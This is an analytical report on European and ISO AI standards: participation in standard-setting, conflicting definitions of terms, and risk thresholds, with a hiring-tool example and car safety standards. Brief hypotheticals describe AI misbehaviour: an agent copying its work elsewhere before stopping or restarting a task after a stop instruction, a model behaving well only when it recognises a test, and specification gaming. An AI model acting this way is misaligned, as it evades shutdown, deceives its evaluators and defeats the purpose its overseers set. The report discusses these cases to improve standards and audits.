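On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new regulation on all European standards to replace the one from 2012. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities. It would also add transparency requirements and guarantee free access to standards that support EU law. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting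 time amid innovation pressures* (2026) mentions a new expert centre to steer the system. The European Parliament and EU governments still have to agree.

The national duty could matter most for researchers, because mirror committees nominate experts and decide votes. Its effect will depend on what counts as "effective" participation, since a national body could invite academics who don't have time to attend. CEN and CENELEC (2025) also want more academics, civil society groups and small firms to take part, and name a lack of knowledge about standardisation as one of the biggest barriers. Courses would help with that, but academics who understand the system may still not have a day a week for it. In its opinion *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the EESC, the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and other groups, asks for adequate funding and clearer governance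 of technical committees.

Other parts of the proposal might work against wider participation. The Commission wants to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, partly by using specifications from outside organisations and letting interim documents support conformity. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, expects this to benefit open source communities, which are often left out of the formal committees. But a group of large companies could also write a specification among themselves and offer it to the EU. Whether that becomes a problem depends on the safeguards the final law attaches to such documents.

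Small firms are not yet satisfied. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), the association SMEunited warns that the proposal could reduce their role to supporting EU legislation, although standards also matter for their competitiveness. The *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December by Small Business Standards, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation, welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation.

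### How to tell domination from presence

Better membership lists would show who took part. To trace who changed the text, researchers would need successive drafts, the comments on them, each commenter's employer and the working group's reasons for accepting or rejecting each comment. They could start with proposals to change "shall" to "should" or the reverse, since these clearly weaken or strengthen a standard.

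In an invented example, companies make 60 proposals to weaken clauses and 30 succeed, while civil society groups make 20 proposals to strengthen clauses and 10 succeed. Both sides succeed half the time, but the standard ends up weaker because companies had the resources to submit three times as many proposals. Funding more civil society participants might correct this. If only two of the 20 civil society proposals had succeeded, adding participants might achieve little, and the way the committee reaches decisions would need attention.

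The second pattern still wouldn't prove domination, because experienced company experts may write better comments. Outside engineers could rate the technical quality of each proposal without knowing who wrote it. If companies' proposals were accepted much more often than others of the same quality, that would be strong evidence of undue influence. Interviews with people who left the committee could reveal objections that they never raised because they expected to lose.

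The employers' names are the hardest part to get. Comments from the enquiry reach the working group through national bodies, so a comment listed as German may come from a university, a union or the local office of an American company. The mirror committees would have to supply these names, and could protect individuals by replacing them with categories such as "large company" or "consultant, client undisclosed". EN 18286 would be a good first case because its text is final and a study could no longer disrupt the negotiations.

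## What happens to safety concepts once a standard defines them?

The dispute over "risk" in ISO/IEC 42001 began with a definition that nobody in SC 42 had questioned. The committee keeps most of its shared definitions in ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). This document defines terms in seven groups, such as data, neural networks and trustworthiness, but sets no safety requirements. The definitions are there partly so that writers of other standards can reuse the wording.

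A standard can import all the definitions in ISO/IEC 22989 with one sentence that cites it. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification known as TS 8200, lists ISO/IEC 22989 as a normative reference and applies its definitions. So does ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2023). *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on automated driving, finds the same definition of an AI system in two more standards. Standards Australia (2023) adopted the vocabulary word for word, and Europe has adopted it too. A contract that cites any of these standards takes on the definitions, even if neither party has read them.

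### Four definitions compared with researchers' usage

ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as forecasts or decisions, for "a given set of human-defined objectives". *What's Really Different with AI?* points out that this definition could include any program that follows rules written by people. A tax calculator would qualify. Safety researchers usually use the term for a trained model together with its instructions, tools and filters, and many worry that such a system may pursue objectives nobody defined.

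ISO/IEC defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances", which no real system can do. Researchers normally ask whether performance survives a particular change. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft of Part 3 in SC 42's robustness series, keeps the phrase but makes it usable by separating unusual conditions within a system's intended domain from conditions outside it, and by requiring developers to specify the disturbances in advance. For a system designed to recognise the German spoken in Germany, a poor microphone is an unusual condition within the domain, while Austrian German is outside it.

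Reliability means consistent intended behaviour and results, which is close to how researchers use the word when they count how often an agent completes the same task. But the standards have been inconsistent about how reliability relates to robustness. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found that a draft of ISO/IEC 22989 treated reliability as part of robustness, while a draft of ISO/IEC 25059 treated robustness as part of reliability. The published version of ISO/IEC 25059 still puts robustness under reliability, yet it also lists reliability among the circumstances that robustness covers. If a supplier advertises a "reliable" system, the buyer can't tell whether anyone tested its robustness without asking which document the supplier used.

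Controllability is the property that lets a human or another external agent intervene in how a system works. TS 8200 also requires that the system be able to show its state to the controller and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. Researchers who study loss of control also want to know whether a system would resist intervention. A coding agent with a working stop button could pass a simple test of whether it carries out instructions, even if it would sometimes copy its work to another server before stopping.

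The controller can also be another program, so a system can be controllable in this sense without any person watching it. The AI Act requires oversight by people, and TS 8200 describes controllability as only a technical prerequisite for human oversight.

### "AI system" in ISO/IEC 22989 and the AI Act

The AI Act has its own definition of an AI system. The draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, takes its wording from the Act.

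| Element | ISO/IEC 22989 | AI Act and prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Engineered | Machine-based |
| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit |
| Inferring outputs from inputs | Not mentioned | Required |
| Acting without people | "Varying levels of automation", in a note | "Varying levels of autonomy" |

The first enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), makes two small edits to the Act's definition. It drops the opening words "means a" and changes "may" to "can". In a standard, "may" gives permission, so the original wording could have seemed to permit AI systems to change their behaviour after release. The draft doesn't list ISO/IEC 22989 as a normative reference, so the ISO definition has no direct role in it.

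JTC 21 changed some other definitions more. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The draft keeps this, but adds a note from ISO/IEC 22989, where performance is a "measurable result". For testing in real-world conditions, the draft cuts the end of the Act's definition, partly because that text refers to specific parts of the law.

Cross-references can also be wrong. In the draft's entry for "intended purpose", the number after "AI system" points to the definition of "testing". The committee can easily fix this before publication, but ISO/IEC 25059 was published with a similar mistake. For more on controllability, that standard refers readers to a clause of ISO/IEC 22989 that gives examples of machine learning algorithms.

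### What happens when one requirement uses both definitions

Suppose a hospital's contract requires a supplier to use the European standard to manage the risks of every AI system, and TS 8200 to verify each system's controllability. One of the supplier's products warns nurses about possible sepsis by applying fixed rules that doctors wrote, such as thresholds for temperature and heart rate. The product fits the ISO definition of an AI system but probably not the Act's, because it doesn't infer how to produce its warnings.

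The supplier would then have to verify that staff can intervene in the program, but would not have to manage the risk that it misses a patient. Two auditors could draw up different lists of the hospital's AI systems without either making a mistake. If a definition in a harmonised standard conflicts with the Act's, the Act's prevails, but a private contract has no such rule unless the parties write one into it.

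The conflicting meanings of "autonomy" are a more serious problem for safety requirements. In ISO/IEC 22989, an autonomous system can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control or oversight. The AI Act's preamble uses the word to mean some independence from human involvement, which ISO calls automation.

Suppose a clause reads, "Autonomous systems shall have a stop function." An agent that orders a hospital's supplies overnight without approval is autonomous in the Act's sense. But if it can't change its own goal or domain of use, it is only automated under ISO/IEC 22989. If the clause relied on the ISO definition, it would therefore exempt the kind of agent its drafters probably meant to cover.

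A mismatch can also change what a test measures. If robustness means maintaining performance, the result depends on how performance is defined. ISO/IEC 25059 instead uses the term "functional correctness", meaning that the system gives correct results with the necessary precision. A triage program that still rated patients correctly when the network was busy, but delivered the ratings two hours late, would remain functionally correct while no longer achieving its intended purpose.

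### Safety terms that the vocabulary lacks

ISO/IEC (2025) called a vote on a draft generative AI amendment to the vocabulary (Amendment 1). The table compares how the vocabulary's 2022 edition, this draft and TS 8200 treat five concepts common in safety research.

| Concept | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Alignment | A short description in the draft amendment, but no entry |
| Deception by an AI system | No entry |
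| Specification gaming | No entry |
| Capability elicitation | No entry |
| Loss of control | TS 8200 uses the phrase without defining it |

The draft amendment describes alignment as the effort to keep how people use a system, and the outcomes, "aligned with the values and expectations of humans" and with human-centred goals. This definition is circular and doesn't specify whose values count. It also covers outcomes but not what produces them, so a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test could seem aligned until people used it for real work.

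The text would go into a clause on societal impact, not the list of terms and definitions. Other standards could quote it, but applying the vocabulary's definitions wouldn't automatically bring it in.

TS 8200 uses "loss of control" in its definition of a safe state. The closest term it defines is "out of control state", an unsafe state in which a system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". The possible reasons include communication failures, limited resources and "system defection", which probably means a defect. The list is open-ended, so it arguably includes a model whose training led it to ignore instructions. But "cannot" describes a system with a cut cable better than a model that receives a stop instruction and continues anyway.

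Capability elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance, for example by giving it better instructions or tools. Without a shared term, two laboratories can both report that a model failed a dangerous task, even if one asked it once and the other spent a month trying to make it succeed.

The draft amendment discusses hallucinations, jailbreaks and prompt injection. The committee may have addressed these problems first because ordinary users and security specialists were already familiar with them.

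It also adds an entry for "AI model", defined as a "model used in an AI system". This definition leaves the boundary between models and systems unclear, a problem that *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) aims to resolve.

### The two amendments

ISO published the vocabulary about four months before ChatGPT came out. Amendment 1 adds definitions of large language models and foundation models, and countries voted on it between August and November 2025. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) had given the amendment 36 months, with a target publication date of 26 October 2026. The catalogue entry for the European version, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), lists 17 March 2027 as the planned publication date. On that schedule, the European vocabulary will not define large language models until more than four years after ChatGPT's release.

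Amendment 2 is the likely place for new terms on agentic AI, but its public listings don't give a subject. The project began on 26 October 2025 under SC 42's working group on foundational standards, according to *Information technology*, an entry from the German standards body DIN. A separate DIN entry shows that JTC 21 started a project that December to adopt the amendment in Europe. In January 2026, the entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* still listed it as a newly registered project. If it also takes 36 months, it will come out in October 2028.

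ISO/IEC 22989:2022 already defines an "AI agent" as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts "to achieve its goals". This definition arguably covers both a thermostat and a program that spends a day rewriting software. It doesn't help a committee decide who is responsible when one agent passes work to another, or which tools an agent should be able to use.

The vocabulary distinguishes, perhaps by accident, between an AI agent, which has "its goals", and an AI system, which has "human-defined objectives". Much alignment research is about what happens when such goals and objectives differ, so the working group could define misalignment mostly with words the vocabulary already contains.

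### Whether to define terms early

Shared definitions make results easier to compare. If two companies report a rate of specification gaming, a buyer needs to know that they counted the same behaviour. An auditor also needs a definition to justify a finding, because a company can reasonably object to failing an audit over a term the standard never defined.

People may wrongly treat the definition as complete. The word "cannot" in TS 8200 may have seemed sufficient to experts thinking about machines that lose their connection. But if an agent accepts a stop instruction and later restarts its task, a company required to prevent an "out of control state" could argue that the agent was never in one. An auditor who disagreed would have to rely on the open-ended note or on another clause.

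A very broad definition avoids this problem but does little to distinguish one system from another. ISO's 2022 definition of an AI system already covered systems that generate content, so it didn't need to change to include chatbots. The corrected version, which ISO/IEC (2026) now supplies for national editions, keeps the same wording. But the definition also covers a tax calculator, so a company can't use it to decide which systems need the most careful testing.

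The best compromise for safety terms is to define behaviour that an outsider can observe and leave disputed causes out of the definition. This would work for specification gaming, but deception is harder to define this way. A definition that required intent would force an auditor to establish what a model was trying to do, while one that required only a false statement would include ordinary hallucinations. SC 42 therefore has good reason to describe concepts like deception in explanatory text before giving them terminology entries.

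### Researchers' options

The most lasting option is to propose an entry for the shared vocabulary through a national mirror committee. The entry might define specification gaming as "behaviour by which an AI system satisfies a stated measure of success without achieving the documented purpose of the task". It could include the example of a delivery program that reduces late orders by cancelling any that are about to become late. The word "documented" matters because an auditor can check a written purpose but not what a manager had in mind.

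Amendment 2 is open to change while its text is being drafted. In mid-2026 the catalogue also listed ISO/IEC 22989:2022 as under review, so countries may be able to request other changes. An accepted term would reach many standards, but only after years of work, and only those that cite a recent enough edition. ISO/IEC 25059, for instance, refers specifically to the 2022 edition.

Adding a note to an existing entry is a smaller request. ISO/IEC 25059 took its definition of functional correctness from an older software standard and added a note that AI systems usually don't provide it in all circumstances. A note under "out of control state" could specify that the term includes a system that receives a stop instruction but delays or evades it. The researcher should also propose replacing "cannot" with "does not" in the definition, so that the note doesn't contradict it. Notes can do more than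 offer examples. In its risk management draft, JTC 21 put a "shall" in a note to make clear that "activities" means all activities.

Defining a term within a single standard is usually quickest, since only the people working on that standard have to agree. Other committees can copy the definition if they find it useful. TS 8200 takes several of its definitions from other standards and marks the source under each one.

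However, local definitions can clash. In the draft on neural network robustness, "stability" means that outputs stay the same when inputs change in specified ways. In TS 8200, "system state stability" means that a system's parameters and observable characteristics stay the same over time. A model can be stable in one sense but not the other. A researcher who needs a local definition should therefore search existing vocabularies first and choose a new, more specific term if the obvious word already has another meaning.

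## Why do AI standards prescribe procedures but not safety thresholds?

After a committee agrees on a definition of risk or robustness, it still has to decide whether to require a particular level. SC 42 and JTC 21 have mostly let the companies that build AI systems choose the level themselves. The draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

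### Three kinds of requirement

Management system requirements cover how an organisation works, process requirements cover the steps it takes for a particular product, and performance requirements cover what the product must achieve.

| Kind | Example for a hiring tool | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | Top management makes a named role responsible for approving risk controls | ISO/IEC 42001 and about half of EN 18286 |
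| Process | The company tests the tool for language bias before selling it | prEN 18228 and the rest of EN 18286 |
| Performance | Qualified applicants reach the shortlist at similar rates, whatever their first language | None of the three sets a limit |

ISO/IEC 42001 sets up a cycle in which a company plans how it will govern AI, carries out the plan, checks the results and improves. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, explain that an ISO/IEC 42001 assessment covers the organisation, whereas EN 18286 covers whether each of a defined set of AI systems complies with the AI Act. They work for BSI, which sells certification, but the distinction matches what the Commission's Joint Research Centre wanted, namely standards that focus on systems and products. "Quality" in EN 18286 means meeting legal requirements, so a hiring tool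 can be of poor quality even if employers are very happy with it.

The clauses of EN 18286 on leadership, planning and staff resemble those in ISO/IEC 42001. Two other clauses cover each product from design to retirement. Under CEN's October 2025 enquiry draft, companies must write verifiable requirements for each system, control their suppliers and monitor the system after release. Their test plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results, but the company chooses the limits. The draft does set some numbers, such as the deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for anything else.

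For risks to people, EN 18286 requires a risk management system and says companies can use prEN 18228 for it.

### A hiring tool under prEN 18228

Suppose a company sells a tool that uses another firm's language model to score CVs and passes the highest-scoring applicants to a recruiter. Under the May 2026 draft from CEN-CENELEC, the company would follow these steps.

The draft treats **acceptability criteria** as company policy and places that policy under management's responsibilities. One worry is that the tool favours people who write in their first language. The company could set either of two objective criteria for equally qualified applicants. It could require that second-language writers reach the shortlist at least four-fifths as often as everyone else, or it could allow a gap of at most 5 percentage points between the two groups' shortlisting rates.

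**Hazard identification.** The company describes the tool's intended purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the characteristics that could create risk. It then lists hazards and the situations in which they could lead to harm. Here, the model's sensitivity to phrasing is a hazard, and it causes harm when a qualified nurse scores below the cut-off and nobody reads her CV. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that companies have to consider an agent's autonomy at this stage, including which actions need a person. The company would have to list more hazards if the tool sent rejections itself.

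Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements for AI recruitment tools into 488 questions (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). To find out what drives a score, for example, a company can remove one CV attribute at a time and see how the score changes. Punzi and colleagues also found that companies using a closed model may struggle to get the evidence they need, because its developer has to share only high-level information with them.

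Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the company has a lot of freedom in estimating both. Suppose the tool sometimes loses a page of a CV, but a test on 300 CVs finds no such errors. The company could report a probability of zero. A more cautious company would use the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which is about 1% (3 ÷ 300). With 50,000 CVs a year, that could mean 500 damaged applications. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the estimate also depends on how the event is defined. Harm may be very unlikely in any single use of a system but much more likely to occur at least once during the year.

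According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the AI Act requires companies to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The Act doesn't supply the thresholds, so the hiring company uses its own. It tests the tool on 200 qualified applicants from each group, and the tool shortlists 50% of first-language writers and 41% of second-language writers. This passes the four-fifths criterion (41 ÷ 50 = 0.82) but fails the 5-point one (50 − 41 = 9).

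The draft has a hierarchy of risk controls. The Act's order is to remove or reduce risks through design, then add safeguards for the remaining risks, then give users information and training. The company first makes the tool score a fixed list of skills instead of free text, which raises the second-language rate to 44%. It then has recruiters read the CVs just below the cut-off, which raises the rate to 46%. Finally, it warns customers not to skip that review.

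**Residual risk.** The remaining gap is 4 points, so the tool now passes both criteria. About 400 of every 10,000 qualified second-language applicants still miss a shortlist they would have reached at the other group's rate. The company must also judge the overall residual risk, and the draft has a separate process for setting the criteria for that. The company has to weigh the language gap against lost pages and any other hazards, although they have no common unit. After release, it collects information and reviews its judgments.

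Under the four-fifths criterion, the original tool would have passed with about 900 people affected instead of 400. The Act requires companies to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, so an authority could still object to the original tool. But the authority would have to argue about what was feasible, because neither the Act nor the draft gives a number for the gap.

The choice also affects requirements outside risk management. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, explain that a company's risk management helps determine what counts as "effective" human oversight or "appropriate" data for its product. If the hiring company accepts a large language gap, it can also justify less varied test data.

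### Why the committee leaves out the number

prEN 18228 has to work for exam marking and border control as well as hiring. As Bisconti and Galisai argue, a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. A single limit for all these uses would be either too lax for some or impossible for others.

The committee also lacks agreed failure rates to start from. Car standards can set numerical targets for hardware faults because engineers have long records of how components fail. Nobody has comparable records for language models that score CVs, and laboratories testing the same model may get scores that differ by several points. Gasiola and colleagues also note that the Commission hasn't presented a specific method for calculating risk under the Act.

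A limit on the language gap is partly a judgment about how much unfairness applicants should bear for the sake of faster hiring, so better data wouldn't settle it. The Commission said in its impact assessment for the Act that it couldn't quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, explains that EU product law was designed to keep political decisions with the EU institutions and leave "purely technical" ones to standards bodies. A committee made up mostly of company employees and consultants has good reason to avoid deciding how much discrimination is acceptable.

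However, the decision is still political when a standard leaves the threshold to the company, and the company profits from a lenient answer. The people affected may have little say. The EN 18286 enquiry draft gives recruitment as an example where consulting workers is "essential", but the clause only says that the company "should consider" consultation, so a company can skip it and still conform.

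A poorly chosen threshold could also do lasting damage. US regulators adopted the four-fifths ratio in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in hiring. It treats shortlisting rates of 5% and 4% the same as rates of 50% and 40%, although the second gap is ten times as large in percentage points. If JTC 21 wrote the ratio into a harmonised standard, companies would have little reason to improve once they reached it, and replacing it could take years.

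prEN 18228 also follows the precedent of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, whose scope likewise requires objective criteria without specifying acceptable risk levels. The draft borrows some of that standard's vocabulary.

### Can a company follow every step and still sell an unsafe system?

The hiring company could choose a generous criterion, run a small test, record everything properly and sell the tool. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) makes this objection to management system standards and to NIST's risk framework, which govern "whether risk management happens, not what testing the system reveals".

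Gasiola and colleagues call one version of the problem "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever way of measuring risk suits them. A company that treats unobserved harms as having zero probability has an incentive to collect less data. It could still satisfy an auditor who checks only whether it has a criterion, a test plan and a signed report.

Where the Act requires assessment by an outside body, that body can run its own tests if the company's are unsatisfactory. But providers of hiring tools can assess their own products, so there may be no outside audit before release. An outside tester would also need a limit to compare the results with, and the only one available might be the company's own.

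The best defence of procedures is that they make a lenient choice visible and harder to change later. A company that must set its threshold before testing can't quietly move it after a bad result. If applicants complain, an authority can ask why the company accepted a 9-point gap when a competitor accepted 3. Article 82 of the Act also lets authorities require action against a system that complies but still presents a risk. Most of these advantages over having no standard depend on somebody investigating, probably after the tool has rejected people.

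When nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards require companies to release a system in stages, with safeguards and monitoring as more people use it. They also want companies to maintain an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The hiring company would then have to defend its 5-point limit, and an auditor could challenge its reasoning. Staged release suits harms that show up quickly. It would work less well for hiring, because rejected applicants rarely find out why they were rejected, and employers don't see how those applicants would have performed.

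### Would sector standards supply the thresholds?

Bisconti and Galisai mainly propose leaving thresholds to sector standards. For instance, a clinical standard could set minimum sensitivity and specificity for a triage system, while a rail standard could use the same basic tests with different limits.

In medicine, thresholds for specific products can work alongside a procedural standard. ISO 14971 leaves manufacturers to decide what risk is acceptable, while the EU's specification for HIV tests sets thresholds those tests must meet. HIV testing is a narrow task with a clear right answer, in a field with established laboratories and regulators.

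Hiring has few of these advantages. There is no laboratory reference for whether an applicant was qualified, and employers disagree about what they want. The further standards that the Commission is supposed to request are for products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, so they would not cover hiring tools. Someone would have to create a committee of employers, unions and discrimination experts, which would face the same value judgment that JTC 21 avoided. That committee would at least be better equipped to make the judgment, and it could set different limits for different kinds of hiring.

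Bisconti and Galisai warn that sector standards also create a new gap, because an AI authority and a sector authority may each assume the other is responsible for a particular control. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes a benchmarking institute to take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers inadequately. Such an institute could produce the measurements that sector committees need, but the EU institutions would still have more legitimacy to decide how much discrimination the law tolerates.

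### What researchers can contribute without setting a threshold

Several parts of prEN 18228 need research even if the standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Annex A gives examples of hazards, with the scenarios, situations and harms that follow from them. A researcher who finds a new failure can describe it in that form, and companies that read the annex will find it harder to call the failure unforeseeable. The annex is informative, so companies don't have to test for everything in it.

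Annex D concerns objective evidence for acceptability criteria. For the hiring tool, a useful study would measure the language gap that human recruiters show without the tool. If that gap is 12 points, a tool with a 4-point gap may be an improvement, but if it is 2 points, the company will struggle to defend a 5-point limit. The human result shouldn't automatically become the limit, since recruiters may discriminate too.

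Controls need their own trials. For example, having recruiters read CVs that score just below the cut-off may achieve nothing if they just agree with the score. Researchers could test this by hiding the score from a random half of the recruiters and comparing the two groups' decisions. If a control works in repeated trials and becomes common practice, the draft's state-of-the-art requirement would make it difficult to leave out.

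Test plans may offer the best opportunity, because a clause can demand precision without saying how much risk is acceptable. If two groups of *n* applicants reach the shortlist at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the 95% margin of error on the gap is roughly:

1.96 × √((*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)) / *n*)

With rates of 50% and 46% and 200 applicants per group, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the company's final gap of 4 points could be as large as 14. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,800 applicants per group. A standard could require companies to compare the upper end of this range with their own limit, instead of the measured gap. The hiring company would fail its 5-point limit until it ran a larger test or reduced the gap further, and running a small test would no longer make it easier to pass.

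## What do car safety standards show about standardising machine learning?

The car industry faced many of JTC 21's problems first. It already had a detailed safety standard when neural networks came into use, found that much of the standard didn't fit them, and has been adding documents since. It still has no full international standard for machine learning in vehicles.

| Document | First published | What it covers | Example for an emergency braking system |
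|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2011 | Faults in electronics and software | A short circuit blocks the brake signal |
| ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | 2019 as a PAS, 2022 as a full standard | Harm without any fault, from limits of sensing or design | The camera works, but low sun hides a pedestrian |
| UL 4600 | 2020 | An assurance case for autonomous products | The developer must argue, with evidence, that a car with no driver is acceptably safe |
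| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | AI elements in vehicles | The training images include too few children |

### Why a neural network doesn't fit ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, a company identifies hazards and rates each one from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). The rating determines how rigorous the work must be. For software rated C, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, where the software keeps working in a reduced way after an error. For software rated D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy. Engineers write a specification, divide it into smaller pieces, write the code and check each piece of code against its specification.

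*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) showed where machine learning breaks this chain. A programmer can write down exactly when a brake light should come on, but nobody can write complete rules for recognising a pedestrian. Developers supply examples instead, and a training set always leaves some cases out. Tests can show that a network learned the examples, but not that the examples cover every hazard. The paper recommends partial specifications where possible, such as a rule that rejects any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall.

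Salay and colleagues also assessed the 34 techniques that the standard lists for individual units of software. About 40% did not apply to machine learning. One is a rule against using a variable name for several purposes, but a trained network has no such names. Other techniques needed adapting, because a reviewer can't walk through a network's weights like lines of code. They proposed that the standard state the intent of each technique, such as making software easier to understand, so that developers could achieve it in other ways.

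A single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands is harder to fit to ISO 26262, which expects engineers to divide software into parts and check them separately. Any parts that form inside the network can change when developers retrain it, so Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging this design.

Specification gaming fitted the old standard better than one might expect. Salay and colleagues imagine a car that is penalised for driving too close to others and learns to avoid the penalty by exploiting a weakness in its sensors, so that they no longer detect the distance. They trace this to a fault in the reward function, which ordinary fault analysis can handle. Drivers who stop paying attention because the car usually steers well are a harder case, since nothing has malfunctioned.

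A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), went through the software part of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement and proposed changes for supervised learning. ISO/PAS 8800, published six years later, has an annex that also analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. This doesn't prove that the committee used the earlier work, but research that follows a standard's structure and identifies which requirements need new wording is unusually easy for a committee to use.

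### SOTIF's four areas

SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality". ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs although every part works as designed. It includes foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult crosses an empty road at noon, and tests show that the car brakes | A parked van hides half of a pedestrian, and tests show that the detector often misses such people |
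| **Unknown** | Someone crosses in a carnival costume that nobody tested, but the detector would recognise them | Someone crosses carrying a large mirror, which nobody tested, and the detector would miss them |

Developers reduce known hazards by changing the system or restricting where it operates, then testing again. They have to search for unknown hazards, for instance by driving in new places or generating unusual scenes. They can never find every hazardous situation, so they estimate how likely a car is to meet one they have missed and judge whether that risk is acceptable.

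In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues used SOTIF to build an emergency braking system in a driving simulator. Some of their tests randomly varied the numbers in each scene, such as speeds and distances, by up to 10%. This could reveal an unexpected reaction to a familiar scene. But the simulator contained only what someone had put in it, so these tests could never have produced the person with the mirror.

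### A pedestrian detector under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance on developing the AI itself. A company first decides which parts of the vehicle the standard applies to. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, puts the AI system and its models under ISO/PAS 8800 and keeps the vehicle function as a whole and its conventional parts under ISO 26262.

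Borg and colleagues finished their work before ISO/PAS 8800 came out. They used AMLAS, a method from the University of York, but its steps are similar enough to those in ISO/PAS 8800 for their detector to serve as an example.

The first step is to set safety requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving them from several sources, including the system's function, the range of inputs it will receive and weaknesses that people discover in use. Borg and colleagues restricted their system to rural roads in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h and no more than one pedestrian. They required the detector to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m and to produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images. The second limit is probably stricter because a driver can still brake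 for a pedestrian the system misses, but can't counteract sudden braking when no pedestrian is there.

ISO/PAS 8800, like prEN 18228, leaves the company to choose such numbers. Borg and colleagues took another of their limits, 93% accuracy within 80 m, from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that it suited their system. When a standard doesn't set a threshold, an illustrative number can become a real target.

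The data had to cover the full range of distances, walking speeds and viewing angles. The team scripted 4,928 scenes with eight human figures, only one of them a child. It used different figures for training and for the final test, so the detector could not pass by memorising the training figures.

After training the detector, the team added a second network to reject images unlike the training data. This network worked badly at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 m away. The final test images gave these results:

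| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 1,000 images within 80 m | 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Partly hidden pedestrians missed | No separate limit | 16% | 22% |

The second network solved the problem of false detections but caused many more misses, though still within the limit. More worryingly, the detector can miss more than a fifth of partly hidden pedestrians with little effect on the average, because they appear in only about 0.5% of the images. Borg and colleagues recorded this weakness in their log of errors but still concluded that the system met its requirements. A standard could prevent this by requiring a separate limit for each important group of cases.

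The team also tested the complete braking system in 25 scenes with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions. The system braked every time, but the car hit the pedestrian in two scenes. In one of them, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and braking barely slowed the car. The detector had worked as intended, so a test of the detector alone would not have revealed the problem.

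### The assurance case

The main claim in an assurance case for this detector might be that it is acceptably safe on rural roads in daylight. That claim rests on smaller claims about the requirements, data, training and tests, each of which needs evidence. Even the small system that Borg and colleagues built needed 34 items, from data requirements to test results.

ISO's August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example argument for supervised learning and shows how to justify each assumption, reasoning step and piece of evidence separately. A reviewer of the pedestrian detector could accept its average miss rate and still ask why that rate shows that partly hidden people are safe.

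UL 4600 centres the assessment on the assurance case. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), it also attaches safety performance indicators to parts of the case. If a company claims that its detector rarely loses track of a pedestrian behind a parked car, it could count how often this happens on the road. A rate above the expected level would show that the claim is wrong, perhaps before anyone is hurt.

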